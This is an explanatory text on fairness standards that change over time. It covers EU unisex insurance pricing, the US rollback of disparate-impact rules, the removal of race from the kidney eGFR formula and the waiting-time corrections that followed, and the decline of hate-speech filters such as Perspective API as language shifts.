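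In 2011, before the EU ban on pricing insurance by sex, German men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more for car insurance than comparable women, according to calculations from one insurer's data (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014, *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*). At most ages sex made little difference, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than comparable men. The economics consultancy Oxera compared quotes from early and late December 2012, just before and after the ban took effect, in *‘Equality’ in insurance pricing* (2013). Young women's car insurance became more expensive in Germany, Italy and the UK. The new price for life insurance was generally much closer to the old male price than to the lower female one, probably because more men buy it. Oxera used a single typical customer and only the three cheapest quotes, so its figures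 are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. The ban did not require insurers to raise women's prices, because they could also have equalised prices by charging men less (Newcastle University, 2016).

Removing sex from the formula didn't remove all its influence, because related inputs can take its place. Among German drivers in their early twenties, men had more powerful cars than women. When an insurer drops sex and fits its formula again, engine power can therefore get some of the weight that sex had. In a simulation by Aseervatham and colleagues, dropping one input raised the weight of a related input from 4.0 to 5.2. Their predicted prices matched the insurer's real prices almost as well without sex (a correlation of 0.836) as with it (0.838). That is weak evidence that other inputs replaced sex, since sex hardly affected most customers' prices to begin with.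 Their comparison by age is more informative and shows the largest proxy effect for young women.

They also tested a remedy in which the insurer first fits a formula that includes sex, so that engine power is weighted only for its own effect on claims. The insurer then charges each customer the average of the prices the formula gives for a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. The insurer has to know its customers' sex to remove its effect from prices, and the resulting prices predict claims slightly less well. EU guidelines do not require this method, and they allow inputs related to sex if those inputs are genuine risk factors in their own right. The ban is still part of British law, yet men typically pay more for car insurance than women, according to Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*.

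A new definition of bias can also change the behavior that the data records. *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation* (Jaspersen, Richter and Soika, 2015) studied 18,764 German pension contracts sold between 2011 and 2014 and found that both men and women chose less guaranteed protection after the ban. The researchers had expected the sexes to move in opposite directions, because the ban made each guarantee cheaper for one sex and more expensive for the other, and they could not explain the result with certainty. Whatever the cause, an insurer that trained a model on contracts from before the ban would now also be using outdated data.

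Rules on the use of sex in insurance have moved in different directions. Jaspersen and colleagues note that US Supreme Court decisions in 1978 and 1983 stopped pension plans from using separate life tables for men and women, while Japan partly brought back sex-based car insurance prices in 1998.

### Intent and effect in the United States in late 2026

The largest current change concerns disparate impact. In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that a neutral job requirement can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a group and the employer cannot justify it. The Uniform Guidelines' *Questions & Answers*, official commentary on the federal hiring guidelines, applies the same principle to selection tests. Other agencies wrote rules on unequal effects in schools, hospitals, transport and lending.

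In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and to give its enforcement low priority, according to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm. Most of the main federal agencies have since acted:

| Agency | Area | Step taken |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Federally funded programmes | Final rule, effective 10 December 2025 |
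| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Lending | Final rule published in April 2026, with effect after 90 days |
| Transportation Department | Transport programmes | Final rule, effective 11 June 2026 |
| Education Department | Schools and colleges | Final rule, July 2026 |
| Health department | Health programmes | Final rule, effective 24 July 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection | Gave up such cases in August 2026 |
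| Housing department | Housing | Proposal to rescind its rules |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Hiring | Proposal to rescind its guidelines, sent to the White House for review |

The agencies gave similar reasons. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) said its rule restored Title VI's original public meaning and avoided constitutional problems. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the trade commission argued that cases without proof of intent exceed its authority and in effect make companies consider race. Under the new education rule, a school policy that harms one group more than others counts as discrimination only if the harm is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes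 that the health department issued its rule without asking for public comment. The housing entry comes from a tracker kept by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and the hiring entry from Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The effect of these steps depends on where the rule came from. Under Title VI, the ban on unequal effects existed only in agency regulations. The National Law Review explains that the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce it. Once an agency deletes its regulation, a patient or student harmed by a neutral scoring system has no claim under that regulation, and the agency has given up its power to act.

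Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue whatever happens to the guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department's legal office concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they create liability for effects alone. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office wants courts to find a violation only where a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office would also presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. The opinion does not bind the courts, but if they adopted it, the four-fifths ratio that worried the hypothetical hiring firm would matter much less.

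The legal test for bias in lending now depends on the type of loan. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit. Deliberate discrimination remains unlawful. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency cannot overturn that decision. A bank that uses one credit score for both car loans and mortgages could therefore face a claim over the score's effects on mortgage applicants but, under the bureau's reading, not over the same effects on car buyers.

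States have also adopted different standards. On 1 January 2026, Illinois began prohibiting employers from using AI that has the *effect* of discriminating against a protected group. A Texas law that took effect the same day prohibits developing or deploying AI with the *intent* to discriminate, and under that law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A company using the same hiring model in Chicago and Dallas could need two different tests. British law still covers unequal effects. One tribunal found that the way a police force used a colour-vision test, which men fail more often than women, was unlawful indirect sex discrimination.

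The federal government has also changed what it calls bias in language models. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI and criticised a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. If a developer trained a model to show more varied groups of people to correct a bias, the order could treat that correction as a bias. The order applies only to models that federal agencies buy.

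The Supreme Court may soon change what counts as evidence of intent. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that the Court agreed in October 2026 to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Maryland. The schools admit pupils by lottery, and pupils from richer schools need higher test scores to enter it. A group of parents says the district designed this race-neutral system to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. Their share fell after an earlier change in the admissions rules, but lower courts dismissed the case because they are still not underrepresented relative to applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. If it rules for the parents, people could bring a discrimination claim over a model even when a comparison with the applicant pool shows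 no disadvantage.

### Did the standard change, or did people notice a wrong?

People who agree that a practice is now unacceptable may disagree about its past. Some think the standard changed, so the practice was acceptable in its time, while others think it was always wrong and people failed to see it. After the insurance ruling, *End to gender discrimination*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, said the court had "finally caught up" with insurers' discrimination. Oxera described the ban as a crude form of price regulation, adopted through legal argument without much analysis of its effects.

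People can also defend a narrower definition of bias as the correction of a long-unnoticed mistake. When the Transportation Department appeals to the original meaning of Title VI, it implies that decades of rules against unequal effects were wrong from the start. Supporters of those rules can answer that only the government's policy has changed, not the law. Each side tends to present its preferred definition as the original one.

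The disagreement affects what a firm owes the people it has already rejected. Suppose the hypothetical firm learns that its model has been rejecting half of its suitable applicants over fifty. If those rejections became unfair only when the standard changed, the firm has to fix the model for future applicants but owes the earlier ones nothing. If the earlier applicants were wronged at the time, the firm has reason to find them and reconsider their applications. Lawmakers often apply new standards only to future cases because people relied on the old rules. The European court gave insurers 21 months to adapt and left existing contracts alone, even though it had found the exemption incompatible with fundamental rights.

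An organisation can do wrong without being to blame. Blame depends on what it knew or could easily have found out. The firm's own records contained the ages of the people it rejected, so it could have found the gap in an afternoon, but it had less reason to look before the law protected age. After the Justice Department objected in 1986, the Employment Service could not claim ignorance, though it could reasonably say that the experts were still divided.

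Neither account fits every kind of change. In the example with the new ethnic category, the model accepted only 30% of people of Middle Eastern or North African origin before any form listed that category. If that rate was unfair, it was unfair before the category was added, and the addition only made the unfairness visible. The choice between sensitivity and precision is harder to describe as a discovery. In the carpenters' case, each measure disadvantaged a different group, and no later fact showed which measure had been right.

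An organisation can also repair harm before people agree on who was to blame. After American laboratories stopped using a kidney function formula that included race, transplant hospitals credited Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the formula.

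## The kidney formula that stopped being acceptable

Until 2021, American laboratories typically printed two results for the same kidney test, one for Black patients and one for everybody else. Depending on the formula, the result for Black patients was about 16% or 21% higher. Kidney researchers had added this adjustment to make the result more accurate. About twenty years later, the leading American kidney organisations rejected the adjustment because they saw it as a source of inequality.

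The formulas are short equations that a doctor can work out on a calculator. They are deployed models, fitted to patient data and used for years, even though they are not machine learning.

### Why the researchers included race

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys clean the blood. Most adults under 60 have a rate above 90 millilitres per minute, and people whose rate falls below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant. Measuring GFR directly requires infusing a chemical into the blood and tracking how quickly it leaves in the urine, which is impractical for routine care. Doctors therefore estimate the rate (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

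*Establish OPTN Requirement for Race-Neutral Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations* (Poff, 2022) traces the race term to a 1999 study called MDRD. Black participants in the study had higher average blood creatinine than white participants with the same measured GFR. A single formula for everyone would have made Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were, so the researchers multiplied Black patients' results by a correction factor, which was 1.210 in the widely used short version of the equation. A larger research project, CKD-EPI, found a similar difference in 2009 and used a factor of 1.159.

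The multiplier was meant to remove bias in Anne Cleary's sense, so that estimates were no longer consistently too low for one group. Chu and colleagues, quoted in Healio (2021), likewise say that the aim was to increase precision and reduce statistical bias.

The evidence for the multiplier was too weak to justify giving it to three decimal places. Only 12% of the participants in the 1999 study were Black. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the study's staff assigned each person's race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. Poff adds that neither study's Black participants represented the wider Black population, and that the researchers lacked full data on diet, medication and illness, all of which can affect creatinine. Some of the difference they attributed to race may therefore have had other causes.

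### A small multiplier at a fixed threshold

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing donated kidneys. Patients with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner. A hospital can put an adult on the waiting list at any point, but waiting time starts only when the patient's eGFR is 20 or lower or dialysis begins.

The 2009 equation gives a 59-year-old man with 3.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood an eGFR of 18.0 if he is not Black, so his waiting time can start. If he is Black, the result is 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9, and his waiting time can't start until his unadjusted result falls to 20/1.159, or about 17.3. If his eGFR falls by two points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months, and a white man with identical blood tests could have been gaining priority all that time.

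Relatively few people are close enough to the threshold at any one time for this to happen. Poff cites a study of one patient registry in which dropping the multiplier would have moved a third of Black patients with diagnosed kidney disease to a more severe stage, but only 64 people (3%) from an eGFR above 20 to one of 20 or below. The higher results could also delay care earlier in the illness, since doctors use eGFR partly to decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

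### Deleting a term and refitting an equation

Critics objected to the quality of the old studies and to the use of race as an input. They argued that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for genetic differences. The calculators offered only "Black" and "not Black", with no option for people of mixed ancestry. As with sex in EU insurance, the change concerned which inputs a model may use, but critics of the kidney formula disputed its science as well as its fairness.

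The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force in 2020. In September 2021 it recommended that all laboratories adopt a new version of the CKD-EPI equation without race. The researchers had not simply crossed out the multiplier. They had *refitted* the equation, which means estimating its other numbers again with race left out. For men with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre ($C$), the two versions are:

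$$\text{2009:}\quad 141 \times \left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159\ \text{(if Black)}$$

$$\text{2021:}\quad 142 \times \left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

The changes look trivial, but they matter at the threshold. For the same 59-year-old:

| Equation | eGFR if not Black | eGFR if Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 18.0 | 20.9 |
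| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2021, refitted | 19.3 | 19.3 |

Deleting the multiplier means using the equation for non-Black patients on Black patients too. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that this underestimates Black adults' kidney function by more than the refitted equation does. Refitting splits the error between the groups, so it also changes results for non-Black patients, whom the old multiplier never affected. A non-Black man of 59 whose old result was 19 gets about 20.3 from the 2021 equation, so he now qualifies for waiting time slightly later.

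According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation rather than a refitted one, but no longer reports a separate value for Black patients, on the grounds that they make up a smaller share of Europe's population. In July 2022 OPTN banned formulas that include race from all its rules, but it lets each American hospital choose among the others.

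### Giving back lost waiting time

The ban applied only to future calculations. Black patients already on the list kept the late start dates that the old formula had given them, so OPTN's board approved a second rule in December 2022. From 5 January 2023, every kidney transplant programme had one year to review its whole list and request earlier start dates for the Black patients affected.

*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022) describes how the committees settled the details. They first planned to make the review voluntary because they expected large hospitals to object to the work. Most commenters wanted it compulsory, since otherwise a patient's credit would depend on whether the hospital chose to take part. The committees also considered giving everyone the same amount of time, but rejected this because the formula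 had delayed some patients much longer than others.

A hospital must instead find an old test result that the multiplier had pushed over the threshold. A patient whose eGFR was 22 with the race term and 19 without it qualifies, but one whose eGFR was 14 with it and 11 without it does not, because either value was low enough to start the patient's waiting time. Many old laboratory reports already showed both values, so the proof was easy to provide. If a report showed only one, the hospital can calculate the other.

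Normally, a low eGFR counts only from the day a patient joins the list, even if the test was done a year earlier. With the correction, it can count from the date of the test. This assumes that the patient would have joined the list as soon as a race-free result reached 20. Some committee members objected to doing this for patients already on dialysis, arguing that late referral harms people of every race and that the formula may not have caused it. Others replied that an inflated eGFR was itself a reason for late referral. Hospitals can rarely establish what would have happened to a particular patient, so the rule gives Black patients the benefit of the doubt, but it gives no such credit to white patients whose doctors were slow to refer them.

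The repair also depends on race, which the reform removed from the formula, because only patients whom the hospital has registered as Black or African American are eligible. OPTN tightened the rule in September 2025. According to Poff (2025) in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, hospitals now need a written procedure for confirming each new patient's race. Hospitals must also tell patients whether they found the necessary evidence.

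### Who gained time, and what happened to transplants

Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that 32% of Black candidates' listings had their waiting time changed in the year after the rule took effect. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, reports that those who gained time tended to be older, female and heavier. They also received kidneys from deceased donors at a higher rate, as expected when priority depends on waiting time.

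The largest study, by Khazanchi and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine, covers 181,314 candidates between January 2022 and June 2025. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), 21,119 people received a correction, equal to about 37% of the Black candidates in the study. Half of them gained at least 1.7 years, and the longest correction was 21 years. Patients wait an average of three to five years for a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so 1.7 years is a large gain.

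When the rule took effect, Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, but the rate for all other candidates fell at the same pace, so the decline doesn't mean the benefit was wearing off.

Moving some candidates up the waiting list moves others down, so the change could have reduced transplants for other candidates. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the rest, who are more than twice as numerous. The study found no significant change for them, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7. That makes a one-for-one transfer unlikely but does not rule out a smaller loss. The total number of transplants was also growing, so other candidates may have missed part of the increase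 even if their own rate did not fall.

Simple before-and-after figures are harder to interpret. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years on either side of the July 2022 ban, a period that overlaps with the waiting-time corrections:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
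| Black candidates whose waiting time started because of dialysis | 63.1% | 51.7% |
| Black recipients who had a transplant before needing dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Black candidates' chance of a deceased-donor kidney within a year | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| Black candidates' deaths per 100 patient-years on the list | 5.14 | 4.27 |

The second row is the clearest sign that the new rules worked as intended, because more Black patients qualified through a blood test instead of having to wait for dialysis. The fourth row is weaker evidence, because the chance of getting a kidney within a year rose just as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, though the rules were not designed to help them. Deaths on the list fell in every group. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared Black candidates with similar candidates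 of other races. The transplant rate rose only among the Black candidates, but deaths fell equally in both groups. The correction therefore probably led to more transplants for Black patients, but nobody has yet shown that it prevented deaths on the list.

Many patients who were eligible for a correction did not receive one. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one hospital had identified as eligible. Of these, 109 received a correction, and 104 did not have the old laboratory results they needed. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Schold found that the share of corrected listings varied between hospitals, and suspects that patients with better access to health care had more old test results. If so, Black patients who had received the least care were the least likely to receive a correction.

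Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where some of the JAMA study's researchers work, points out that the rule does not address other barriers to specialist care and transplant evaluation. The rule corrects waiting-list start dates, so it does not help people who never reached the list.

The correction has not ended the argument over past harm. Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al* reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to sue the organisation that runs much of the transplant system, over a delay he attributes to inflated kidney scores. He is suing under Title VI, and because the old formula used race openly, his claim should not depend on the disparate-impact rules that federal agencies have been removing.

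### Accuracy, diagnosis and drug doses

Some researchers think the reform made the estimates worse. In 2020 Andrew Levey, first author on the papers that introduced both race-based equations, and his coauthors called for more caution. MDedge reports that they wanted doctors to tell patients about the use of race, accommodate those who did not want to be classified, and add a different blood test where it would help.

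Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, makes a stronger case for the old formula. He argues that equal treatment should mean the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same *measured* GFR, and that the old formula achieved this. The 2021 equation tends to overestimate kidney function slightly in non-Black people and underestimate it in Black people. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a chronic kidney disease diagnosis with the 2021 equation.

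His point about accuracy is hard to dismiss. If two groups have different average creatinine at the same true GFR, any creatinine-based formula that omits race must be wrong on average for at least one of them. Refitting the formula only changes how the error is divided between the groups. The task force chose the 2021 equation partly because its possible harms do not fall disproportionately on any one group. That reason is a judgment about fairness, so finding a formula that is more accurate for one group would not refute it.

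Whether an error in estimated kidney function helps or harms a patient depends on its direction and on the decision being made. An estimate that is too low gives a transplant candidate earlier priority, but it can lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys remove. An estimate that is too high can lead to too large a dose.

Drug dosing has a separate problem with old data. Pharmacists have long used the 1976 Cockcroft-Gault equation, which has no race term but is based on a study of only 249 veterans and on creatinine tests that predate modern standards. In June 2026, a coalition of pharmacy organisations urged hospitals to replace it with the 2021 equation, adjusted for the patient's body surface area (National Kidney Foundation, 2026). The main reason to switch is that the newer equation gives a better estimate.

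### A better marker does not settle what is fair

Cystatin C, a protein in the blood, could resolve the conflict over accuracy because its relationship to GFR does not appear to depend on race. The test costs more than a creatinine test, and fewer laboratories offer it. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pooled earlier studies, found that equations combining creatinine and cystatin C had the same average error in Black and non-Black participants, 1.8 millilitres per minute, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain.

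A more accurate estimate may still leave unequal access to transplants. Elaine Ku and colleagues measured how long patients had between becoming eligible for waiting time and reaching kidney failure. Leigh (2022), in *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds*, gives the averages:

| Race-free equation | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine only | 23 months | 22 months |
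| Creatinine and cystatin C | 21 months | 26 months |

Neither gap was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that the better marker could make waiting times less equal. A plausible explanation is that kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients, as other research suggests. They would then have less time between the threshold and kidney failure even if every estimate were perfect.

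In an earlier study, Ku proposed addressing this with separate thresholds for Black and white patients. Healio (2021) reports that Black patients would have to qualify at an eGFR of 24 or 25, against 20 for white patients, to spend equal time in the advanced stages of the disease. This would bring race back into the criteria, but with the opposite effect to the old multiplier, which delayed when Black patients qualified. Whether that would be a remedy or a new bias depends on whether the system should equalise the kidney function at which people qualify or the time they have before their kidneys fail.

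### Heart, lung and donor formulas

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how more medical specialties are moving away from race-based tools. The American heart-risk equations of 2013 had separate versions for Black and white patients and relied on studies whose participants had joined decades earlier. In 2023 the American Heart Association published replacements, called PREVENT, that use more recent patient data and leave out race. The new equations therefore addressed both outdated training data and a changed definition of bias. A patient whose predicted risk drops under PREVENT cannot tell from the two results alone how much of the drop comes from newer data and how much from leaving out race.

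Older formulas for lung tests assumed that healthy Black people have smaller lung capacities than healthy white people, so they lowered the expected result for Black patients. Suppose a patient can breathe out 3 litres and the expected amount is 4. That is 75% of normal, which may lead a doctor to look for disease. If a race adjustment lowers the expected amount by 15%, to 3.4 litres, the same breath becomes 88% of normal and may raise no concern. CERCA, a New York City coalition against race-based medical formulas, successfully pressed the American Thoracic Society to change its recommendation. The change can also hurt patients, because a lower score may count against someone who needs to pass a lung test for a job or an operation.

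OPTN has also removed race from the index it uses to rate donated kidneys. In early monitoring, OPTN (2025) found that 34.4% of Black donors fell into a better category than under the old formula. Across all donors, 11.1% moved to a better category and 11.7% to a worse one. As with the kidney function equation, refitting the formula also changed results for people who aren't Black.

Adopting a new formula can be slow even after experts agree on it. David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, told the magazine For The Record that each of more than 6,000 American hospitals has to decide for itself, and some clinics depend on outside laboratories that must reprogram their systems.

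### What carries over to machine learning

The kidney case would have been harder at almost every step if the equation had been a machine-learning model. Anyone could see the number 1.159 in the equation and work out how it changed a patient's result of 18. A complex model might have no race term and still learn similar differences from postcodes or medical history, so removing one input might change little.

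The hospitals ran each patient's old data through an acceptable formula and looked for decisions that would have been different. A lender or employer could do the same for rejected applicants, but only if it had kept the inputs it scored and not just its final decisions. In the single-hospital study, missing test results prevented the repair for 38% of eligible patients.

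## Moderation filters and language models when words and norms change

Platforms use moderation filters to decide whether to hide or delete posts. A filter's standard for abuse comes from thousands or millions of posts that people labelled in the past. Some words in those posts have since changed meaning, and people's views about who may use them have changed too. Unlike the kidney equation, the filter has no single term that can be removed when standards change.

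### How a filter learns what abuse looks like

Work on a filter usually starts with *annotation*. People read posts and label each one abusive or harmless, following a written definition. A learning algorithm then looks for features that separate the two sets. In a very simple filter, every word gets a factor:

$$\text{factor} = \frac{\text{share of abusive posts that contain the word}}{\text{share of harmless posts that contain the word}}.$$

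The filter starts with the overall odds that a post is abusive, multiplies them by the factor for each word in the post, and removes the post if the result passes a threshold.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which meant ham before it also became a political insult. Suppose annotators had labelled 10,000 posts as abusive and 90,000 as harmless, and "gammon" appeared in 2 of the abusive posts and 90 of the harmless ones. Its factor, the rate in abusive posts divided by the rate in harmless ones, would be 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2, so the filter would treat the word as a sign that a post is harmless. If the insult catches on and the word appears in 30 of every 10,000 abusive posts, while its rate in harmless posts stays the same, the factor should be 3.

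Slurs can also change in the other direction. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe how "queer" was widely considered a slur until LGBT people reclaimed it as a name for themselves. With made-up numbers for each case, the filter goes wrong in these ways:

| Change in the language | Factor the filter learned | Correct factor now | Result |
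|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless word becomes an insult | 0.2 | 3 | The filter misses abuse |
| A group reclaims a slur | 6 | 0.1 | The filter removes harmless posts |
| A new insult appears | 1 (no examples) | 8 | The filter misses abuse |

Modern filters process whole sentences, so they can distinguish a word used in a recipe from the same word used as an insult if their training posts include both. They still have trouble with uses that hardly existed when the annotators labeled those posts.

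Under the earlier classification, this is concept shift, because the same text now has a different chance of being abusive. Outdated data is harder to separate from a changed definition here than in medicine, because whether a post is abusive depends on its readers' judgment, while whether a patient died does not depend on anyone's opinion. When a slur becomes less offensive, the way people use the word and their standard for judging it change together. Di Bonaventura and colleagues say that such changes are notoriously difficult to disentangle, and they do not attempt to do so.

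### Missed abuse and wrongful removal

A missed insult harms the people it targets, while a wrongful removal harms the post's author and anyone who would have wanted to read it. To check its filter for fairness, a platform therefore has to measure both the share of abuse against each group that the filter catches and the share of harmless posts by each group that it removes.

A filter can wrongly flag a group's harmless posts and also miss abuse aimed at that group. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the most widely used filter and found that it flagged posts by LGBTQ people and posts in African-American English too often, but missed much of the hatred aimed at marginalised groups. It was poor at detecting implicit hate and sometimes labelled replies arguing against hate as hateful. Raising the threshold for removal would spare more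 of these groups' harmless posts but let through more abuse aimed at them. Weidinger and colleagues add that platforms have mistaken sex education for adult content and demoted it, and that marginalised people may rely more than others on safe places to talk online.

### Twenty models and six years of posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how models cope with changing language. They took English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, dated 2017 to 2022, and had 20 models classify them. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and also included specialised hate-speech classifiers and two commercial moderation services. The researchers scored each model separately for each year and each type of post, using a measure called F1. For hateful posts it is

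$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where a true positive is a hateful post that the model flags. F1 is 1 if the model makes no mistakes and 0 if it catches nothing. These are the scores of five of the models on hateful posts:

| Model | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
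| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Perspective API | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa-dyna-r3 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Most models got worse at recognising hateful posts over the period and better at recognising harmless ones. mT0-large's score on harmless posts, for example, rose from 0.55 to 0.63. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older associations, for which they have seen more evidence, and so miss newer insults.

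Much of the decline has a simpler cause. F1 depends on the base rate, as precision does. If a share $p$ of posts is hateful, and the model has sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ps}{ps + (1-p)f + p}.$$

The published scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, but only about 30% of the 2022 posts. They also imply that GPT-4o caught 80% of the hateful posts in 2017 and wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless ones. If those rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of hateful posts alone would have lowered its score from 0.76 to 0.64, most of the way to the actual 0.60. In 2022 it still caught about 80% of hateful posts, but it wrongly flagged roughly 36% of harmless ones. FLAN-T5-xl got worse at both tasks, catching about 65% of hateful posts, down from about 72%, and wrongly flagging about 29% of harmless ones, up from about 21%. Some of the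 decline is therefore real, but less than the yearly scores suggest.

The decline is also weak evidence of how models handle language that is new to them. The models' known training cutoffs fall between September 2021 and October 2023, so GPT-4o had data from after the last post in the test. The later posts may have been harder to judge. A comparison with a model trained on each year's posts would show whether they were. And all 20 models are well behind those available in late 2026.

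### New words and fixed benchmarks

In a second experiment, the same researchers used 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair meant the same thing, but one contained a word that had emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". A reliable filter should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so for 9.4% and GPT-3.5 for 14.9%. Perspective API changed its label for only 2.9% and was the most accurate model in this test. Some models never changed their label, but most of these gave every sentence the same label. The experiment did not include pairs that differed by an ordinary synonym, so some of the changes may come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than from the words being new.

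Developers usually test hate speech detection on a fixed *benchmark*, a collection of posts whose labels never change. Benchmarks go out of date just as filters do. If an old benchmark labels 100 friendly uses of a reclaimed word as hateful, a model that follows current usage will score worse on those posts than one that has not kept up.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the models' rankings on four such benchmarks with their rankings in the two experiments. The eight correlations range from -0.31 to 0.19, and the researchers conclude that benchmarks are an unreliable guide to performance on changing language. These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only 20 models. For the HateCheck benchmark, the correlation with the yearly scores was -0.27, with a 90% confidence interval from -0.59 to 0.13. All eight intervals include zero, and each is at least 0.69 wide on a scale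 from -1 to 1.

The reported correlations also don't match the scores printed in the same paper. Ranking the models by those scores gives positive correlations for all eight comparisons, ranging from 0.57 to 0.75, with 0.70 between HateCheck and the yearly scores. The published calculation therefore probably contains an error. Judging by the printed scores, models that do well on fixed benchmarks also tend to do well on dated posts.

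One exception is RoBERTa-dyna-r4, which had the best score on HateCheck (0.95) but came only ninth on the dated posts (0.59). Its developers had trained it over several rounds on posts that people wrote to fool earlier versions. An earlier version with less of this training scored much lower on HateCheck (0.62) and slightly higher on the dated posts (0.60). Extra training of this kind can thus raise a benchmark score by 0.33 without making a filter any better at judging real posts.

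### Perspective API, a yardstick that kept changing

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a part of Google, that has scored the toxicity of text from 0 to 1 since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment roughly as a rude or disrespectful one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it to measure abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it.

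Jigsaw's own early tests revealed a serious bias. Harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores just because they named an identity. The word factors above show how this can happen. If "gay" appears mostly as an insult in the training comments, a filter learns to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw published the problem and ran a public competition to solve it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider.

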